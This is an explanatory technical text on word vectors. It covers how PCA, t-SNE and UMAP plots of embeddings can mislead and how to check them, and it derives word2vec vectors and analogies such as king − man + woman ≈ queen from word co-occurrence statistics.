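4. Draw each word at the point $(u_1\cdot x_i,\;u_2\cdot x_i)$.

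These directions are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix $\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, and the variance along each is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. With $D$ dimensions, the plot's share of the total variance is

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_D}$$

For the five-word toy matrix used earlier, the eigenvalues are 9.0, 2.1 and 0.7, so a flat plot keeps 94% of the variance and leaves out 6%. The words land at these points:

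| Word | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| the | −2.79 | −2.15 |
| cat | −2.12 | 0.88 |
| dog | −1.13 | 2.12 |
| sleeps | 0.45 | −0.59 |
| barks | 5.59 | −0.26 |

"Barks" has by far the longest vector and accounts for over two thirds of the variance along the horizontal axis, so that axis mostly separates it from the other four words. "Cat" and "dog" are 1.6 apart in the plot but 2.2 apart in the original space. A PCA projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them, so words far apart in the plot are at least that far apart in the original space, and words that look close may also be far apart there.

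With real text, the plot usually leaves out much more of the variance. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, used PCA to plot 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a 768-dimensional vector from a language model. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance. That is about 25 times what two directions would hold if the variance were spread evenly, so the axes reflect some structure, but the plot still looked like a fuzzy cloud. For 23,800 mouse brain cells, the first two components held 49%, and the plot clearly separated three major classes of cell.

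Another problem with PCA plots of word vectors is that the horizontal axis may separate frequent words from rare ones, since Mu and Viswanath found that the strongest directions largely track how common a word is. Colouring the points by frequency is a quick way to check for this.

### How t-SNE works

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) in 2008. It keeps near neighbours together and largely gives up on longer distances. It starts by turning the distances from each word $i$ into probabilities of picking another word $j$ as its neighbour:

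$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)},\qquad p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. The user sets it indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each word should have. With a perplexity of 30, the software adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the probabilities are as spread out as an even choice among 30 words. Words in crowded regions therefore get smaller widths than isolated words. This evens out differences in density, so the size of a cluster in the plot is a poor guide to how spread out its words were in the original space.

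Next, t-SNE gives every word a position $y_i$ in the plane and computes a second set of probabilities from those positions:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This formula uses the t-distribution, which falls off more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. Before normalising, a bell curve of width 1 gives two points at distance 3 a similarity of 0.011. In the plane, two points have to be 9.4 apart to get a similarity that low. Moderately distant words need more room in the plane because it has much less space than the original 300 dimensions. The slower fall gives them that room and also makes gaps look wider.

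The software then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A pair with $p=0.01$ and $q=0.0001$, meaning close neighbours drawn far apart, adds 0.046 to the total. If the two values are swapped, meaning distant words drawn close together, the pair's own term is almost zero. The objective therefore puts most weight on keeping neighbours together. At each step, a pair moves closer if its $p$ is larger than its $q$ and further apart if it is smaller. Most programs begin with early exaggeration, multiplying every $p_{ij}$ by a constant so that neighbours gather quickly. Many layouts cannot be improved by any small move, so a different starting position can give a different plot.

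*Visualizing Representations* (2015), a blog post by Christopher Olah, includes a t-SNE plot of word vectors with separate areas for cities, food, body parts, feelings, relatives and verbs of travel. Olah points out that the axes have no real meaning, and that the only really meaningful thing is which points are close together. He also used t-SNE to plot the vectors that an LSTM translation network had computed for English sentences, each taken just after the sentence ended. He was surprised that the sentences grouped mainly by their first word. One possible reason he gives is that the network was then about to produce the first word of the translation. Other researchers have plotted phrases this way, including negated ones.

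### UMAP and the choice of method

UMAP, published in 2018, grew out of a faster version of t-SNE. It builds a graph that links each word to its nearest neighbours, then lays out the graph in the plane. The number of neighbours serves the same purpose as perplexity in t-SNE. De Bodt and colleagues compare both methods to a physical system in which neighbours attract and all points repel. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter and look more distinct.

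In their Wikipedia example, UMAP separated the broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE broke them into smaller ones, such as individual countries within a group of countries. Across four datasets, t-SNE scored best at preserving local neighbourhoods. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method that tries to reproduce all the distances, scored best at preserving the overall arrangement. However, MDS gave no useful picture of the Wikipedia text because the distances were nearly all the same.

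t-SNE is the natural choice for finding small groups of related words, and UMAP suits broader topics. PCA is better for judging whether two groups are far apart, whether one word is unlike all the rest, or whether an axis means anything. It is also the usual choice for showing a shape, such as the circle that the months form. Neither t-SNE nor UMAP is a good first choice for showing gradual change. Both methods highlighted separate clusters in data from cells sampled during development, and didn't show the continuous progression that other methods showed.

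Both can also exaggerate the separation between groups. De Bodt and colleagues give an example from genetics, where a child with parents from different continents may appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two clusters. Similarly, a word with two senses, such as "seal", could end up among the animals.

### The same picture from weak clusters

Suppose a t-SNE plot shows two tight groups of words with a wide gap between them. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that the width of the gap is no guide to how well separated the groups were originally. They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each word, let $a$ be its average distance to the other words in its group and $b$ its average distance to the words in the nearest other group:

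$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The average of $s$ over all words is close to 1 when the groups are widely separated and close to 0 when they hardly differ. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a positive average, there is another whose average is arbitrarily close to 0 but whose possible final t-SNE plots are exactly the same.

This happens because t-SNE gives the same result after adding any constant to all the squared distances. Take two groups with squared distances of 1 within a group and 9 between groups, and add 100, so that they become 101 and 109. For a word and a member of its own group, the neighbour probability is now

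$$\frac{e^{-101/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_k^2+100)/2\sigma^2}}=\frac{e^{-100/2\sigma^2}\,e^{-1/2\sigma^2}}{e^{-100/2\sigma^2}\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/2\sigma^2}}=\frac{e^{-1/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $d_k$ is the original distance to word $k$. The factor containing 100 cancels, and it cancels in the same way for words in different groups. With just two words in each group and $2\sigma^2=4$, a word gives its partner a probability of about 0.79 and each of the other two words about 0.11, both before and after the change. The width $\sigma$ stays the same too, because perplexity depends only on the probabilities. Since t-SNE uses nothing else from the data, the same starting positions lead to an identical plot.

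However, the original distances within groups rose from 1 to 10.05 and those between groups rose from 3 to 10.44, which lowered the silhouette score from 0.67 to 0.04.

Vectors with the larger distances can always be constructed by giving every word an extra coordinate of its own, set to $\sqrt{50}$ for that word and 0 for all the others. Any two words then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds 50 + 50 to their squared distance. Random noise spread over many dimensions has a similar effect, because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the property may be useful, since it can help t-SNE reveal groups hidden by noise.

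For word vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two words is $2-2\cos$. Multiplying every cosine between different words by 0.1 therefore multiplies their squared distances by 0.1 and adds 1.8, and neither change affects a t-SNE plot. A set of words with strong clusters, with cosines of 0.9 within groups and 0.1 between them, gives the same plot as a set with cosines of 0.09 and 0.01, in which all the words are almost unrelated.

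Bergam and colleagues also tried their construction on 2,638 blood cells, and the altered data gave a t-SNE plot that was hard to tell from the original. The construction preserves the order of the distances, so every word would keep the same nearest neighbours. The plot can therefore correctly show which words belong together while greatly exaggerating how distinct the groups are. Many analysts run PCA first and give t-SNE only the leading components. The constant then no longer cancels exactly, but Bergam and colleagues still found similar plots from datasets with very different degrees of separation.

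When the distances between points are nearly equal, tiny changes to them can greatly alter the plot. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart, changed the squared distances by at most 1%, and got strikingly different plots. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data.

### One added point, and outliers that disappear

In another experiment, Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two overlapping clouds in 2,000 dimensions. The t-SNE plot showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but were still visible in a PCA plot.

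In high dimensions, a point at the average is closer to almost every other point than those points are to each other. If all the points are at a squared distance of 1 from one another, the average is at a squared distance of about 0.5 from each of them. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes a large share of the neighbour probability that was previously shared within each cluster. A lower perplexity makes this worse. The effect persisted with 5,000 points, though UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point. In a plot of word vectors, a placeholder for unknown words could cause the same problem if an engineer had set it to the average vector.

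t-SNE has the opposite problem with extreme outliers, which it draws too close to the other points. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the width of that group (or by 1 if the width is less than 1). In a final t-SNE plot with many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, however extreme the original data were, and in practice it was seldom above 0.2. This happens because each word's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1 even if all its neighbours are very far away, so an outlier is always attracted to some other points.

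One example is a set of financial records for 5,050 users, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent users apart from the others, while t-SNE mixed them in. A word with a badly trained vector could likewise look like an ordinary member of a cluster in a t-SNE plot. UMAP also hides outliers, often placing them deep inside clusters.

### Proofs that t-SNE does find clusters

Mathematical proofs also support t-SNE. Shaham and Steinerberger (2017) gave the earliest in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters*, which covers the best possible layout for a family of such methods. Because software may not find that layout, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) analysed the early exaggeration phase in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* and showed that points from the same cluster move towards each other. Their proof did not settle whether whole clusters might merge.

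Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, dealt with this by following the centre of each cluster and proving that the centres stay apart. Their theorem has three conditions:

- Distances within a cluster are mostly close to a single value.
- Squared distances between clusters are larger than those within them by a factor that grows slowly with the number of points.
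- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average cluster's size.

With random starting positions, t-SNE then shows every cluster separately with high probability.

The conditions are surprisingly weak for round, bell-shaped clouds. In $d$ dimensions such a cloud has a radius of about $\sqrt d$, but the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For $d=300$ these distances are about 17 and 4, so the clouds can overlap heavily. Arora and colleagues tested ten clouds with centres half a radius apart. t-SNE separated all ten in its plot, while PCA merged them.

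Arora and colleagues prove that clusters in the data appear in the plot, which is compatible with Bergam and colleagues showing that clusters in the plot may be barely separated in the data. Both results reflect the plotting method's sensitivity to small, consistent differences in distance. This sensitivity helps reveal whether groups exist, but it is misleading about how different they are.

Even a real cluster may not be a separate topic. Arora and colleagues prove that if two clouds of points have the same centre but one is more tightly packed, t-SNE can show the tighter one as a cluster. t-SNE can also fail to show clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which it poorly represented real datasets that had well-defined groups but didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Word categories may well not meet them either, because their sizes are uneven and their edges are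 blurred.

### How people misread these plots

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined how scientists outside computer science use such plots. They counted methods across 21,249 papers, then closely read 71 from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common use was comparing several clusters, which appeared in 65% of the 71 papers.

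Researchers commonly treated the distance between two clusters as a measure of how different they were, even with methods that don't preserve such distances. Some interpreted the axes or quadrants of plots where the directions are arbitrary. Others looked for clusters with PCA, which can merge groups that are separate in the full space. Some ran t-tests on the reduced coordinates, which uses the same data to make the plot and to test it. Papers also often failed to report settings such as perplexity, so readers can't tell whether the researchers picked the plot that best fitted their hypothesis. The review doesn't count how many papers made each mistake, and its sample leaves out linguistics, so it doesn't show how often these errors occur with word vectors.

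Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) also say, in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, that misreading the distances between clusters is an increasingly common problem. The journal version compares two alternatives, densMAP and UMATO, which preserve distances better.

Some critics want to abandon these plots, but De Bodt and colleagues, who include one of UMAP's creators, defend them as a way to find things nobody thought to look for, such as a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. They add that clustering algorithms attract less criticism, although they force every item into a group and so may distort the data even more. But they agree that an idea suggested by a plot needs a separate test, and *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) likewise advises against taking UMAP's pictures at face value. Olah's discovery about first words, for example, is easy to test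 by changing only the first word of a sentence and measuring how far the sentence's vector moves.

### Checking a plot

1. **Choose the words and their categories before looking at any plot.** Categories drawn around visible clusters will naturally match those clusters.

2. **Draw the plot many times.** Try perplexities of, say, 5, 30 and 100, with several random seeds for each. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers changed between runs on some datasets, while on others the plots were extremely stable even though they were fitting noise. Agreement between seeds is therefore not enough, and the paper also perturbs the data before drawing. With word vectors, a natural way to do this is to retrain them on resampled text, as Antoniak and Mimno did for neighbour lists.

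3. **Put a PCA plot beside it.** Give its share of variance, and check for unusual words that t-SNE may have hidden.

4. **Measure how many neighbours survive.** Let $N_k(i)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of word $i$ in the original space and $M_k(i)$ its $k$ nearest in the plot. The average overlap is
$$\frac1n\sum_i\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$
For 1,000 words and $k=10$, random positions would give about 1%. A score of 40% would be far better than chance, but most of the neighbours in the plot would still be wrong.

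5. **If an expected cluster is missing, find out where it was lost.** Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, check the neighbour links before any drawing takes place. A word's precision is the share of its total link strength that goes to words with the same label, and its recall is the fraction of words with its label that it has links to. Suppose "Paris" has links of strength 0.5 and 0.3 to other cities and 0.2 to "cheese". Its precision is 0.8, but if the list contains 40 other cities, its recall is only 2 in 40. If both values are high for most cities and they still don't form a cluster, the layout is at fault. If precision is low, the cause is the data, the labels or the perplexity.

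6. **Compute the silhouette score from the original vectors.** Neighbour overlap depends only on the order of the distances, and precision depends on the same neighbour probabilities as t-SNE, so neither can detect an added constant. The silhouette score can.

7. **Shuffle the labels.** Assign the same category labels to the words at random, recompute the silhouette score, and repeat this 1,000 times. Suppose the real categories score 0.06 and no shuffled version scores above 0.01. The categories then match something real in the vectors, but a score of 0.06 also means that the groups are only slightly separated, however wide the gaps in the t-SNE plot.

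## How word co-occurrence determines the vectors and their analogies

A researcher can approximate skip-gram's word vectors without training a network, using only a table of how often each pair of words occurs together. The calculation shows where the groups and directions in the vectors come from, and why king − man + woman should land near "queen".

### What skip-gram's dot products converge to

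Suppose we list every pair of a word $w$ and a context word $c$ that occur within the same window of a text, including repeats. Let $|D|$ be the length of this list, $\#(w,c)$ the number of times the pair appears in it, $\#(w)$ the number of entries with $w$ as the word, and $\#(c)$ the number with $c$ as the context word. If words occurred independently, the pair would appear about $\#(w)\,\#(c)/|D|$ times. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the actual count divided by this expected count.

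Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed in 2014 that the optimum of skip-gram with negative sampling is a shifted version of PMI. To see why, follow one pair and write $x=v_w\cdot v'_c$ for its dot product. Each time the pair occurs in the text, it adds $\log\sigma(x)$ to the objective. Each occurrence of $w$ also comes with $k$ noise words. A noise word is $c$ with probability $\#(c)/|D|$, and it then adds $\log\sigma(-x)$. The part of the objective that depends on $x$ is therefore

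$$\ell(x)=\#(w,c)\,\log\sigma(x)+k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\log\sigma(-x)$$

The derivative of $\log\sigma(x)$ is $\sigma(-x)$, so at the maximum

$$\#(w,c)\,\sigma(-x)=k\,\frac{\#(w)\,\#(c)}{|D|}\,\sigma(x)$$

Because $\sigma(x)/\sigma(-x)=e^x$, rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$x=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,|D|}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k=\text{PMI}(w,c)-\log k$$

Suppose "dog" appears in 1,000 of a million pairs and "barks" in 500. They would occur together 0.5 times by chance but in fact do so 20 times, so their PMI is log 40, or 3.69. With five noise words per true neighbour, the optimal dot product is 3.69 − 1.61 = 2.08. Noise sampling produces the same pair about 2.5 times, so 20 of its 22.5 appearances, or 89%, come from the text. This equals $\sigma(2.08)$ because the optimal dot product is the log odds that a pair came from the text.

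The derivation assumes that training can set every dot product independently, which would require very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary, from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, had 189,533 words, which gives about 36 billion dot products. With 500 dimensions, the two sets of vectors contain about 190 million numbers, so they can only approximate the PMI table. For $k=1$, the trained model's objective was 29% away from its best possible value when the vectors had 500 dimensions and 7% away when they had 1,000.

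Another difficulty is that PMI is minus infinity for two words that never occur together. A common remedy is to replace all negative values with zero. Levy and Goldberg's intuition is that people readily associate "Canada" with "snow" but find it much harder to think of words negatively associated with "Canada", such as "desert".

They also skipped the network and compressed such a table directly with singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the closest approximation that vectors of a given length can produce, counting errors in all cells equally. With the best settings for each method, SVD matched human similarity ratings slightly better than skip-gram, with a correlation of 0.69 against 0.67 on one dataset. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", skip-gram scored 63% and SVD 45%. The vectors therefore depend both on the ideal table and on which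 errors the method tolerates when the vectors can't reproduce that table exactly.

### The matrix that short vectors approximate

Karkada and colleagues worked out the approximation exactly for a simplified version of word2vec. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together. They replaced the logarithms in the loss with the first terms of their Taylor series around zero. With equal weight on true and noise pairs, the loss for one pair then becomes, up to constants,

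$$P_{ij}\Big(\frac{x^2}{4}-x\Big)+P_iP_j\Big(\frac{x^2}{4}+x\Big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best dot product for that pair:

$$M^\star_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\frac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

The numerator is how far the pair departs from chance, and the denominator is the average of the actual and chance probabilities. If $r=P_{ij}/P_iP_j$ is the number of times more often than chance the words co-occur, then $M^\star=2(r-1)/(r+1)$. This is close to $\log r$ when $r$ is near 1, but stays between −2 and 2:

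| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI | $M^\star$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.24 | −1.43 | −1.23 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.24 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 3.69 | 1.90 |

The limited range may explain why SVD is weak on analogies. According to Karkada and colleagues, a least-squares fit to PMI uses too much of its capacity on the huge negative values of pairs that rarely co-occur. Levy and Goldberg had instead conjectured that skip-gram does better because it gives more weight to errors on common pairs. The simplified model weights errors in every cell of $M^\star$ equally, yet its vectors resemble word2vec's and perform similarly on standard tests. Avoiding the extreme values therefore seems more important than giving common pairs extra weight.

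With equal costs, the total loss is a constant plus a multiple of

$$\sum_{i,j}\big(w_i\cdot w_j-M^\star_{ij}\big)^2$$

where $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a list with one number per word that keeps its proportions when multiplied by $M^\star$, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows. A standard theorem, Eckart–Young–Mirsky, says that the best approximation with $d$ dimensions keeps the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If $\phi_k(i)$ is the entry for word $i$ in the $k$-th eigenvector and $\lambda_k$ is its eigenvalue, the word's vector is

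$$w_i=\big(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\,\phi_1(i),\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\,\phi_2(i),\ \dots,\ \sqrt{\lambda_d}\,\phi_d(i)\big)$$

or any rotation of all these vectors together. On Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that each of the leading directions corresponds to a recognisable topic.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each word has one vector, where word2vec has separate input and output vectors.
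- The approximate loss replaces the real one. The two agree best when dot products are small, as they are early in training.
- The training weights cancel out differences in how common pairs are. Karkada and colleagues argue that this resembles word2vec's practice of dropping many occurrences of common words. For arbitrary weights, they don't know which approximation the model learns, and finding the best one is computationally intractable in general.
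- The $d$ largest eigenvalues aren't negative, which they say is easily satisfied in practice.

They checked the simplifications by training both models on 2 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The two models matched closely, but the proof covers only the simplified one.

### Strong directions come first

The same theory gives the order in which training finds the eigenvectors. Take the easiest case, where the initial vectors already point along the right eigenvectors but are very short. Each direction then grows separately, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. If the variance along direction $k$ starts at $s_k^2(0)$, it approaches $\lambda_k$ after a time of about

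$$\tau_k=\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\,\ln\frac{\lambda_k}{s_k^2(0)}$$

With a starting variance of 0.001, a direction with an eigenvalue of 10 takes 0.9 units of time to learn, and one with an eigenvalue of 1 takes 6.9. Karkada and colleagues also show that directions are learned one at a time when the starting vectors are small but lack the special alignment. The loss falls in steps, and each step adds a direction, until the vectors have no dimensions left.

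Stopping training early therefore has a similar effect to using fewer dimensions, because both leave the weaker directions out of the vectors. Two words that differ only along a weak direction will look like synonyms until the model learns that direction.

### Words as bundles of attributes

The theory so far gives the vectors for any co-occurrence table, but it doesn't explain why real tables lead to analogies. Korchinski and colleagues propose that a word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is royal and whether it is female. Each attribute is +1 or −1 and affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, where each attribute's two values are equally common, two words with the same value of attribute $k$ co-occur $1+s_k$ times as often as they otherwise would, and two words with different values co-occur $1-s_k$ times as often. The strength $s_k$ is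 between 0 and 1, and the factors for all the attributes multiply.

Take royalty with a strength of 0.6 and gender with a strength of 0.4. "King" and "queen" share royalty but differ in gender, so they co-occur at 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 times the chance rate. Doing this for every pair gives:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 2.24 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| **queen** | 0.96 | 2.24 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
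| **man** | 0.56 | 0.24 | 2.24 | 0.96 |
| **woman** | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 2.24 |

The vectors follow in three steps.

1. Take logarithms. The row for "king" becomes 0.81, −0.04, −0.58 and −1.43.
2. Drop the constant component. Every row has the same average, −0.31, so subtracting it from every cell removes the part of the table that doesn't distinguish the words. The row for "king" is now 1.12, 0.27, −0.27 and −1.12.
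3. Find the eigenvectors. In the order king, queen, man, woman, they are ½(1, 1, −1, −1) with an eigenvalue of 2.77, and ½(−1, 1, −1, 1) with an eigenvalue of 1.69. All other eigenvalues are zero.

Multiplying each entry by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the coordinates:

| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.83 | −0.65 |
| queen | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| man | −0.83 | −0.65 |
| woman | −0.83 | 0.65 |

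Then king − man + woman is (0.83 + 0.83 − 0.83, −0.65 + 0.65 + 0.65) = (0.83, 0.65), which is exactly the vector for "queen". The vector for "king" is 1.30 away, so "queen" is the nearest word even without the usual scoring rule, which excludes the words in the question.

The two axes came only from twelve numbers about which words occur together and four about how often a word occurs near itself. The vectors' dot products reproduce the table from step 2. For example, the dot product for king and queen is 0.83² − 0.65² ≈ 0.27.

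### Why the logarithm matters

Attributes multiply in the co-occurrence table, but they add in its logarithm. For attribute $k$, with values $a$ and $b$ in the two words, the logarithm of the factor always has the form

$$\delta_k+\eta_k(a+b)+\gamma_k\,ab$$

This holds even if one value is more common than the other (so $\eta_k$ isn't zero). Adding up all the attributes gives a table with at most one more independent direction than there are attributes, and a word's coordinates are linear functions of its attributes plus a constant. Changing a word from male to female therefore moves its vector by the same amount whatever its other attributes are, so the analogies are exact for any mixture of strong and weak attributes.

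Without the logarithm, an extra direction appears for the product of royalty and gender, separating "queen" and "man" from "king" and "woman". Its eigenvalue is 0.96, compared with 4 for the raw table's constant eigenvector, 2.4 for royalty and 1.6 for gender. In this direction, king − man + woman is at −1.47, while "queen" is at 0.49. If the vectors include this coordinate, the analogy fails because the nearest word to the sum is "king", at a distance of 1.60, compared with 1.96 for "queen".

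One way to measure the damage is the cosine between queen − king and woman − man, which is 1 when the two differences are parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use this kind of cosine to track how consistently a network represents a concept. For the four words, the three possible tables give:

| Table | Royalty eigenvalue | Gender eigenvalue | Product eigenvalue | Cosine of the differences |
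|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratios | 2.40 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| $M^\star$ | 2.51 | 1.47 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Logarithms | 2.77 | 1.69 | 0 | 1.00 |

So $M^\star$, which Karkada and colleagues derive for their approximation of word2vec, is nearly as good as the logarithm. The order of learning also helps. With the eigenvalues of $M^\star$ and a starting variance of 0.001 again, the formula for learning time gives 3.1 for royalty, 5.0 for gender and 34 for the product. If training stopped at time 10, the vectors would contain the two attributes and almost none of the product, and would complete the analogy almost perfectly.

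Raw ratios can still work if all the attributes are about equally strong and the number of dimensions is right. If the strengths are very unequal, the vectors encode products of strong attributes before weak single attributes. For three attributes with strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the eigenvalue for the product of the first two is proportional to 0.72, well above the 0.1 for the weakest attribute. The vectors would then encode "royal and female together" before, say, singular and plural.

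### Why deleting the pairs changes little

In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos tested whether the gender direction comes from sentences that mention a king and a queen, or a man and a woman. They removed the direct co-occurrences of such pairs from the training data, and the vectors still produced the analogies.

The attribute model explains this. Eight attributes give 256 possible words, and each word has only one counterpart that differs from it in gender alone. Deleting the pairs therefore changes only one of the 256 cells in each row. In the remaining cells, "king" still occurs more often with other male words and less often with female ones. In matrix terms, the size of this change grows no faster than the square root of the number of words, while the main eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words. For 256 words, that is roughly 16 against 256, and the gap widens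 as the vocabulary grows. By a general theorem, a small change to a symmetric table can move its eigenvalues only slightly, and eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are well separated also stay nearly the same.

For the same reason, the analogies are robust to other defects. Real languages don't have a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues simulated a vocabulary with twelve attributes and kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words, which deletes over 97% of the table. They also multiplied each remaining cell by a random factor. Analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least twelve dimensions. Too many dimensions can make the analogies worse, because the extra eigenvectors eventually contain only noise. Korchinski and colleagues estimate that this starts at around 16 dimensions when there are eight attributes and random errors of about 1 in each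 logarithm.

A gender direction is therefore weak evidence about how a text treats any particular pair of words. The vectors for "actress" and "actor" can differ in the usual way even if the corpus never mentions the two together, because each vector depends on the word's co-occurrence with thousands of other words.

### The test on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues counted co-occurrences in Wikipedia for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and computed the vectors from the eigenvectors, without training a network. They compared the raw ratios with their logarithms, first adding 0.01 to each ratio so that the logarithm stayed finite for pairs that never co-occurred. The 19,544 standard analogies fall into 13 families, such as plurals, superlatives, and countries with their nationalities.

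The logarithms did better, as the model predicts. Different families became solvable at different numbers of dimensions, which fits the idea that each relation depends on its own eigenvectors, some strong and some weak. Setting the cells for a family's own word pairs to zero hardly reduced accuracy on that family, although it added noisy eigenvectors that spoiled the analogies at high dimensions.

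The test supports the model's predictions about which tables and how many dimensions work, but it is less direct evidence that words consist of independent binary attributes. Many words have no gender, so Korchinski and colleagues extend the model to allow a neutral value, which leaves its main structure intact apart from small corrections. They acknowledge that words with several meanings, like "bank", don't fit the model, and that some attributes are hierarchical (only an animal can be a mammal).

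### The random-walk explanation

*A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora et al., 2016) gives an older explanation. It assumes that every word has a hidden vector and that a writer's topic drifts through the same space in a random walk. Words near the current topic are more likely to appear, so words with nearby vectors tend to occur together. If the hidden vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors is approximately equal to their PMI.

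To get from there to analogies, this line of work assumes that for any other word $\chi$,

$$\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{king})}{p(\chi\mid\text{queen})}\approx\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{man})}{p(\chi\mid\text{woman})}$$

This means that swapping male for female changes a word's co-occurrence with any given word $\chi$ by the same factor, whether or not the swapped word is royal. In the four-word table, with "king" as $\chi$, the ratios 2.24/0.96 and 0.56/0.24 both equal 2.33. In the attribute model, the two ratios are exactly equal for every word $\chi$ because everything except gender cancels.

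Korchinski and colleagues object to the random-walk account for two reasons. First, if the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the main eigenvalues of the PMI table would all be equal, but the eigenvalues computed from Wikipedia vary widely. Second, they consider it unlikely that a space of meanings would have a shape unrelated to the ratios above, since the strongest eigenvectors line up with the relations that analogies test.

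The measured eigenvalues are the stronger argument because they contradict a specific assumption, that the vectors are distributed perfectly evenly. They don't rule out a random walk through a less regular space. The attribute model has the practical advantage of predicting when an analogy should fail, such as when the vectors have too few dimensions to include the relevant attribute.

### From neighbouring words to the next word

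A language model predicts the next word from everything before it, so a table of word pairs doesn't fully describe its task. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, derive the corresponding table for next-word prediction. It has a row for each word and a column for each distinct context in the training text. A cell is 1 if the word ever follows that context and 0 if it doesn't. They then subtract each column's average from its cells. If the vocabulary is *the, cat, dog, sleeps, barks* and only "cat" and "dog" ever follow "the", the column for "the" is (−0.4, 0.6, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4). Words that can follow the same contexts have similar rows, and the model's output vectors come from the table's SVD.

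They illustrate this with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The strongest direction separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Combining the signs of several directions picked out narrower and narrower groups, from animals to mammals to cats. As with word2vec, the stronger directions emerged earlier in training, though their derivation of this order uses a squared-error loss instead of the usual loss for language models.

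The theory assumes that the network has at least as many dimensions as words, that training continues almost indefinitely, and that the vector for each context can move freely. Real models have far more words than dimensions. Long contexts also seldom recur, so most of their columns would contain a single 1 and give no evidence of which words are interchangeable. The theory treats "the small dog" and "the little dog" as unrelated columns, although a real network can generalise between them. It is therefore more useful as evidence that next-word prediction *can* produce such categories than as a description of how a large model learns them.

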